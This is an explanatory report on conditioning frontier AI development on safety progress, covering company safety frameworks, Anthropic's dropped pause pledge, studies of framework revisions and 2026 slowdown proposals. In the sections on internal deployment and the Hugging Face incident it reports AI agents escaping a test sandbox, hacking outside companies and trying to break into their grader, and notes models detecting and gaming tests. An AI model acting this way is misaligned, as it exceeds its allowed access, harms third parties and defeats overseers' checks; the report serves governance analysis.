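# Making frontier AI progress conditional on evaluation and safety progress: commitments and their verification

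## What does it mean to make AI progress conditional on safety?

Making AI progress conditional on safety means that a developer may take its models past a stated level of capability only once its testing and safety work have also reached a stated level. The idea applies to frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. AI companies have written versions of it into their safety frameworks since 2023. In autumn 2026 the heads of two leading developers went further. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing the whole industry, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI capabilities may exceed people's, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

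Most product rules restrict sale rather than development. A carmaker, for example, may design and build more or less what it likes, but has to show that the car is safe before selling it. This approach works badly for AI because, long before any customer sees a model, developers use it to help build the next one.

### How developers build and test a frontier model

Developing a frontier model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous number of examples. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a predictor and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces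 a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good results and penalises bad ones, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The reward can reflect people's preferences or come from an automatic check where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains came increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use, although bigger pretraining runs still helped. A model can therefore become much more capable after pretraining ends, so whoever writes a condition has to decide when to measure the model.

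Developers run capability evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities in one domain. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts the methods by how they gather evidence. The method that takes the fewest resources compares a new model's test scores with those of an older model the developer already considers safe. A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can help with one skill that experts think novices lack and would need to cause serious harm, such as carrying out laboratory procedures for a biological weapon. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a simulated version of the whole attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds.

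A high score on a test shows that a model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since the testers may have prompted the model poorly. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

A safeguard is anything that makes an ability less likely to lead to harm. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, monitoring its actions and protecting it against theft. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An evaluation result alone is not a safety case. If a model fails the laboratory test, the developer still has to argue that an attacker would need that skill, that the testers tried hard to draw it out, and that real users will not have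 better tools than the testers had. If the model passes, the developer can no longer make this argument and has to show instead that its safeguards would hold. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wants developers to build up such cases step by step as their systems become more capable.

### The five parts of a condition

A complete condition states what is measured, the limit, the safety milestone that lifts the limit, what must stop in the meantime, and who checks. An invented developer, Northgate, might write one like this:

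| Part | Northgate's condition |
|---|---|
| What is measured | The share of 200 secret AI research tasks that a model completes without human help |
| The limit | 60% |
| Safety milestone | Northgate's monitoring system catches at least 95 of 100 acts of sabotage that outside testers hide in the model's work |
| What must stop | No model above the limit may write training code, design experiments or produce training data for a later model |
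| Who checks | An outside evaluator that keeps the tasks, runs both tests and can read the logs of Northgate's computers |

Northgate's newest model completes 128 of the 200 tasks (64%). The evaluator reports the score, and Northgate stops using the model for any work on its successor. Staff may still use it for other things, including safety research. In the first sabotage test, the monitoring system catches 81 of the 100 planted acts. Engineers rebuild the system, and eleven weeks later it catches 96. The limit then rises to 75% and comes with a harder sabotage test.

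Without an agreed measure, the condition covers "dangerously capable" models, and Northgate's managers and its critics will disagree about which models those are. With a measure but no limit, nobody can say whether 64% is too high.

Without a milestone, the limit either becomes permanent or people lift it when they lose patience, whether the monitoring catches 81 acts of sabotage or 20. A milestone that doesn't match the risk is nearly as bad as having none. For example, excellent filters against questions about biological weapons would not stop a model at Northgate from quietly sabotaging research code.

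If the condition does not list what must stop, Northgate can announce that it has passed the limit, publish a report and carry on. But a list that is too broad can also block safety work. Pachocki argues that concrete progress on alignment, the work of getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards, has mostly been intertwined with general AI progress. His example is the monitoring of a model's written reasoning, which researchers could not do until models reasoned in writing. A ban on all work with the 64% model would stop the engineers who need that model to test whether their monitoring can catch it.

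Without an outside checker, the people who stand to lose eleven weeks decide whether they have to. They could lower the result from 64% to 59% without lying, by testing a slightly earlier version of the model, prompting it carelessly, or counting half-finished tasks as failures.

### Where in a model's life a condition can apply

A condition can apply at four points:

- **Starting a training run.** This is the most cautious choice, since the risky model never comes to exist. It is also the hardest to base on evidence, because nobody can test a model before training it. The developer has to extrapolate from earlier models and from the size of the planned run.
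- **Using the model inside the company.** The concern here is what the model might do with access to the company's own code, data and machines.
- **Using the model to build its successor.** This is one kind of internal use, but it carries a separate risk, which is speed. A model that does the company's accounts does not bring the next model any closer. Northgate's condition applies only at this point.
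- **Releasing it to the public.** This is where ordinary product rules apply, and where outsiders can see most.

A condition that applies only to release leaves both kinds of internal use unrestricted. Northgate could comply while keeping its 64% model in-house indefinitely, using a thousand copies of it to work on the next model, and selling only a weaker, well-guarded version.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why this gap matters. Companies often give their own staff "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. They can also let an internal system change experimental code and launch training runs, which customers' chatbots can't do. Outside users, researchers and journalists look for faults in released products, but they can't examine internal ones. How a company uses its best model internally also affects which products it develops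 next, and how soon. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published by the research organisation Apollo Research in April 2025, said that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. Some laws have since begun to mention internal use, but Kwon and Casper found gaps in all four American and European frameworks they examined.

AI systems can also cause harm while a developer is testing them internally. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This happened during a test, with no customer involved, so a rule about what customers receive would not have covered it.

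### Thresholds, rates and halts

People who favour "slowing down" can mean different things by it. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers a duty. It is usually part of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. Company frameworks mostly take this form. A threshold need not slow anyone down, because a developer whose safeguards are ready in time can continue without pausing.

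A rate limit caps how much a developer's models can improve in a given period. Northgate might promise to gain no more than ten points on its research tasks in any six months. This would prevent a sudden jump from 40% to 59%, which its 60% limit would allow. But at ten points every six months, Northgate could still go from 60% to 100% in two years, even if its monitoring never improved. A rate limit gives people more time to improve safety but doesn't ensure that they use it well, so it needs a safety milestone too if progress is to depend on safety.

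Pacing means deliberately slowing capability progress, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have done so. He says he does not mean a halt to training.

A halt stops the work itself. The best-known call for one is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all developers for a pause of at least six months in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. The letter called for a verifiable pause but, as Fortune (2023) noted, did not say how to verify it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

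A halt can also be conditional. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support. Those are milestones of a sort, but the statement names no test for either. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to pause when evaluations find dangerous abilities, comes closer to a full condition. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". But "sufficiently" leaves open how dangerous a capability must be to require a pause, which a full condition would settle with a measure and a limit.

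### Why recursive self-improvement makes timing matter

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Suppose Northgate needs twelve months to produce its next model, and each new model makes development one and a half times as fast. The gaps between models shrink from twelve months to eight, then to about five, then to about three and a half. If proper safety testing takes six months, it fits into the first two gaps, but from the third gap on, each new model arrives before testing of the previous one is finished.

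The numbers are made up, and a shortage of chips or slow experiments could slow capability growth. Safety work might also speed up, which is why Pachocki wants to use automated research for alignment. But the example shows how a testing schedule that works today can fail within a few model generations even if nobody relaxes it.

Accounts differ on how much AI is speeding up its own development. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. OpenAI's figures from the same month, which Fortune (2026) reported, show that AI development still depended on people. Experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, but people still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents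 four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Pachocki nonetheless had "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

If he is right, a check at release comes late. Northgate could use its 64% model for months to develop a successor while preparing the model for sale, and the successor may already be in training by the time a regulator blocks the sale. Waiting until the acceleration is obvious is also a problem, because each company is under pressure not to be the only one that slows. Employees of frontier developers made that point in a July 2026 statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing, because such tools do not yet exist. Amodei's outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*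 (2026) lists speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement as a separate principle from pacing the frontier.

Delay also has drawbacks. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that they are needed to defend against dangerous AI built or used by others, above all in computer security. A condition like Northgate's partly answers that argument, because staff can keep using the current model to find and fix weaknesses while work on its successor is paused. This helps less if a rival that accepted no condition builds a stronger model in the meantime.

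## What did company safety frameworks promise, and what became of the promise to pause?

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) without waiting for its rivals to make similar commitments. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to protect them. Eleven other developers later published safety frameworks. Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its policy in February 2026.

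### The first if-then commitments

The 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the day. ASL-3 covered models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, and required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic pledged to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

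The policy also set a testing schedule, with fixed numbers for the effort testers should put into drawing out a model's abilities and the safety margin they should leave. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped several of those numbers, because particular methods went out of date too quickly, and lengthened one testing interval from three months to six. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was still well short of each threshold.

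OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and develop it further only if it rated high or lower. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out in May 2024 and named "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection.

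That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the job of checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that have published frameworks since.

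Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the general form of these promises in September 2024. In one of his examples, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get it to do so. People who disagree about when or whether such a model will arrive can still agree to the promise, because it requires little until a model has that ability. But the developer must then do everything it promised at once, when it has a valuable new model and its competitors may have one too.

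### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its staff could no longer rule out, as they had for earlier models, that the model could give serious help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon, but they had not established that it could.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. Opus 4 no longer clearly met the first test, so it had to meet the second. Requiring the developer to show that a model is safe is probably the policy's best feature, since a developer that has to wait for proof of danger may wait too long.

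Anthropic put classifiers around Opus 4. These are separate programs that read what users ask and what the model answers, and block help with such weapons. Anthropic also tightened its protection against theft of the model. Most users would have noticed little. Anthropic later said the policy had pushed it to build better classifiers, and judged the cost reasonable.

The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not have to stop training. If they had not been ready, executives could have approved temporary measures. If those had not been enough, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model and pause the training of any equally capable one until its security was adequate.

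On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 standard so that security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model. That may well be right, but in the same month Anthropic was writing the standard, deciding whether it had met it and planning a product launch.

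### How the pledge went

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. The demanding safeguards went into the second group, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". New "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" set public goals on which the company would grade itself, but it said explicitly that these were not hard commitments.

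According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old rule required Anthropic to stop training past a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. In its announcement, Anthropic explained the rewrite at length but never used the word "pause".

Part of Anthropic's explanation was that thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such a study ended. With evidence this weak, it could not persuade other companies or governments to act, and politics in Washington had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

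Anthropic also doubted that any company could build the later safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting models from theft. The report's highest security standard is designed to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND called it "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main argument, though, was about competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. In a TIME interview quoted by Semafor, one executive saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

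Critics thought Anthropic had gone back on its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A companion post with the same title reported that some observers now considered safety commitments from any AI company worthless. It also raised the question of why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic could not keep to it.

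*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic on the day of the release, anticipated this reaction. It pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones, but conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". In the comments, the writer added that if-then commitments were always supposed to work by leading to regulation, rather than through voluntary pauses.

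Anthropic had the right to revise its pledge, but used it early. By its own account, the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen". The difficulty of the later safeguards is also a weak reason for dropping the pledge, because the 2023 wording committed Anthropic to pause if models got ahead of protections. The argument from competition is stronger, but it supports making a pause depend on what rivals do, which is a smaller change than giving up the general duty to pause. Anthropic did keep a version of this conditional pause.

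### What the current frameworks require

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
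| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, with much stronger security |
| A widely trusted model with access to sensitive systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, and on how Anthropic monitors it | Make a strong argument that models will not do this |
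| Models automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment, improve the search for jailbreaks, and publish reports that outsiders review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed thieves, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic's own plan does not oblige it to stop training. Its two remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix, and both depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold. First, if Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Second, if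 it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

To apply either rule, Anthropic has to know a good deal about models that other companies keep private. Neither rule covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the case that originally worried Anthropic. For other situations, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

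OpenAI kept a firmer written commitment to stop. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how such frameworks change, lists no version of OpenAI's framework later than Version 2, from April 2025. That version sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. One way to reach Critical in self-improvement is to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that speed for several months. OpenAI can therefore speed up a great deal before the halt applies. It may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

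In version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025), Google DeepMind called for a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. For levels that concern AI research, it also called for one before large-scale internal use. Both requirements apply to using a model, not to training it. Version 3.1 followed in 2026. Zhu found that the company has also made its AI research threshold vaguer. It once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The later text refers only to acceleration over "historical rates", so outsiders have no number to check against.

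Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies used loose phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had final authority.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic can reach its automated-research threshold in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or AI progress might accelerate dramatically, for which Anthropic requires all of the following:

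- It observes, or expects, twice the rate of progress that it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
- The automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. These gains multiply, so doubling the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold gain. Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

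Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision covered a case in which AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays the same because other sources of progress run out. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

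On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced, in an amendment to the documents for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on how fast it was progressing overall and on what it expected of future models, not on anything it had seen current models do. The day before the announcement, in its safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the judgement uncertain. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compares the amendment with earlier drafts. On 26 October Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it admitted that this had already happened. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible that Anthropic's models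 had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

It makes sense to count expected acceleration because, as Zinner points out, by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already finished. But expectations give outsiders little to examine. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

The announcement changed little that outsiders could see. Anthropic said that it was still "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow. It had already finished one item in its plan, an automated system for finding jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by 6 October the system had met the company's goal of at least matching the outsiders it pays to find jailbreaks. The policy also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly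 capable" model. But Anthropic based its announcement on future models, so it is unclear whether any existing model qualifies as "highly capable".

Compared with Northgate's condition, Anthropic's has a measure and a limit, but crossing the limit does not stop anything. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its plan for the threshold did not call for this, and pausing releases does not require pausing training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the October filing as saying that the company would not pace the frontier on its own. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this promise has no test attached and nobody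 outside the company to apply one.

### How openly companies change their promises

Anthropic's retreat from the pledge made the news. To find out how many changes go unnoticed, Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covered, how binding it was, or what had to happen when a model crossed a threshold. For each material change, Zhu asked whether a reader of only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

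Companies published an account of what had changed for eight of the twelve revisions. The other four were all by xAI, which published no accounts. The eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The companies left 118 of these (30%) out of their accounts. For another 134 (34%), they mentioned the commitment or its general subject but not how it had changed. Zhu's headline figure of 64% "silent" changes combines the two groups, so it includes more changes that a careful reader would have known to look for than changes left out entirely.

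| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Missed altogether | Missed or only partly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 15% | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 31% | 67% |
| OpenAI trial version to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 24% | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 41% | 75% |
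| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 11% | 48% |

Excluding new commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Companies were also less open about these changes. They did not fully identify 70% of them, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, when Anthropic dropped the pause pledge, it also stopped promising to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not mention this in its account of the revision. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. In version 2, it replaced this promise with an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes covered the replacement.

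Anthropic was also the only company to publish redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit. It published them for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0.

The study has weaknesses. Zhu wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently, and the additional coders were all Claude models, made by one of the companies under study. Two of them agreed with Zhu only moderately on whether a company had announced a change, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over what counted as partly announced, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure.

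The figures also depend on how finely one divides a document. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers the 64% to 49% and the 30% to 20%. Under Zhu's rules, a commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weakened. Without these mixed cases, the share of weakenings is still 70%.

The evidence that companies are quieter about weakenings is thinner. Zhu's significance test treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share an author and an announcement. The pattern does appear in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision had an even chance of showing it, seven or more would do so about 3.5% of the time, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Failing to mention a weakening also doesn't prove that a company meant to hide it, since most of the texts are public and people summarizing their own changes may describe the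 ones they cared about.

### How good the promises were

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed how much the frameworks committed companies to do. They scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

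All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Without a stated limit on risk, nobody can show that a company should have paused. Seven of the companies also scored zero on internal audit.

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues conclude that higher scores appear feasible now. That is plausible for any single practice, since at least one company has already committed to it, but less certain for all of them together, because no company has yet had to take on the combined burden.

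Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company that writes good promises and ignores them would outscore a careful company that writes little down. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore does not mean that it is 34% safe, or twice as safe as a company with 17%. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. Their standard comes from an earlier paper that shares an author with the study, and other experts might choose different criteria or weights. But the study includes the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so a company can dispute any score it disagrees with.

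Scores also go out of date when companies revise their frameworks. The study appeared in December 2025, two months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so the highest score went to a version that still contained the promise to pause.

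## What have the companies proposed and done since mid-2026 to slow the frontier?

In June 2026, four months after giving up its promise to pause on its own, Anthropic called for a way for the leading developers to pause together. By the end of November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had published several further plans, more than a thousand employees had signed a joint statement, and six companies had signed an accord at the White House. Almost nothing in these documents is binding. The delays so far have come from companies acting alone. OpenAI twice stopped some of its training after its agents broke out of test environments. Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run and now waits two weeks before using each new frontier model to work on its successors.

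### June and July: asking for a brake

In June, Anthropic proposed a coordinated pause mechanism, which would let the leading developers stop at the same time. This would address the reason Anthropic had given for dropping its pledge, which was that a careful company falls behind if it stops alone. oracore.dev's *Anthropic is right*, an editorial in favour of the idea, argued that developers need a shared way to stop before some failure forces governments to improvise one. It noted that OpenAI wanted governments, not private firms, to set the rules. The best objection, in its view, was that a slowdown agreed among today's leaders could turn into a cartel that shuts out smaller developers, while the most aggressive developers carry on in secret.

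In the same month Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, described political institutions as slow and called for rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), the rules would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Outsiders would have to test these models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, for loss of control and for automated AI research, and the government could block an unsafe release. This power would not cover models that a company keeps for its own use, but Amodei's November proposals would.

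OpenAI proposed a Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, lists what the company is asking Congress for: common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, rules for reporting incidents, better national preparedness, and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wants the safety requirements to apply to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier and not to start-ups. A shared measure of self-improvement would be useful, but someone would still have to decide how much self-improvement to allow.

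The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the US government only to back international work on the tools, both technical and for governance, that pacing automated AI development would need. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but wrote that society "may need the option to buy time".

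The wording probably explains why so many people from rival companies could sign. People who expect to need a slowdown next year and people who think one very unlikely can both want the tools to exist. But the statement leaves open who would decide to use them, and on what evidence. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

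In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project interpreted "pace" as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction. The project suggested that it may be good to start with domestic regulation instead of waiting for an international agreement. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for the employees' claim that AI research is moving quickly towards full automation, but were less sure what would follow.

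### The Hugging Face incident and the September proposals

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that as details came out, many people grew "far more alarmed" about both the models and how well the companies supervised them.

Amodei proposed a slowdown on 12 September for two reasons: the incident had occurred, and AI had begun to speed up its own development. He was worried because the agents had acted as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the system grading them. The damage was small because the agents' abilities were limited, but he feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network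 of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his own forecast, and it assumes that capability grows quickly while alignment does not improve. He also asked other companies not to treat the incident as OpenAI's failure alone, since similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

OpenAI's leaders also called for caution in September. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki urged "extreme caution" over the rapid rise of machine intelligence but committed OpenAI to nothing specific. Lehane came closer to a commitment on 9 September, when he said OpenAI would slow or stop developing or deploying any system it could not sufficiently safeguard if going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. If the company could not meet "certain safety bars" without slowing capability growth, he said, it should put the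 bars first. He also said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely. OpenAI still decides which risks are unacceptable, but Lehane wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He offered to start on voluntary standards with other companies whether or not the government helped.

Amodei's plan had three steps, each binding more people than the one before:

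1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

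The second step is the one that would slow the frontier, but he gave no figure for the rate. He wanted the extra time to be spent on alignment. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong in training, and he thought even one or two more years of this work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure.

Parekh (2026) recalls in the newsletter post *AI* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed the essay within hours. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, and Washington then called the whole thing a hoax.

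### The White House Accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) counts six companies in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among them. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, which include internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny.

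The Accord has no legal force (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that it did not rule out later legislation. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

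That is a little harsh, because an external audit is more than self-policing if the auditor is independent and can publish what it finds. Amodei also credits the Accord with advocating industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But its four layers concern how a company supervises its work, not how fast the work goes, so a company could pass every audit and still double its rate of progress. The Accord is useful for pacing mainly because it brings in companies, such as Meta and xAI, that had not put forward slowdown plans like Anthropic's.

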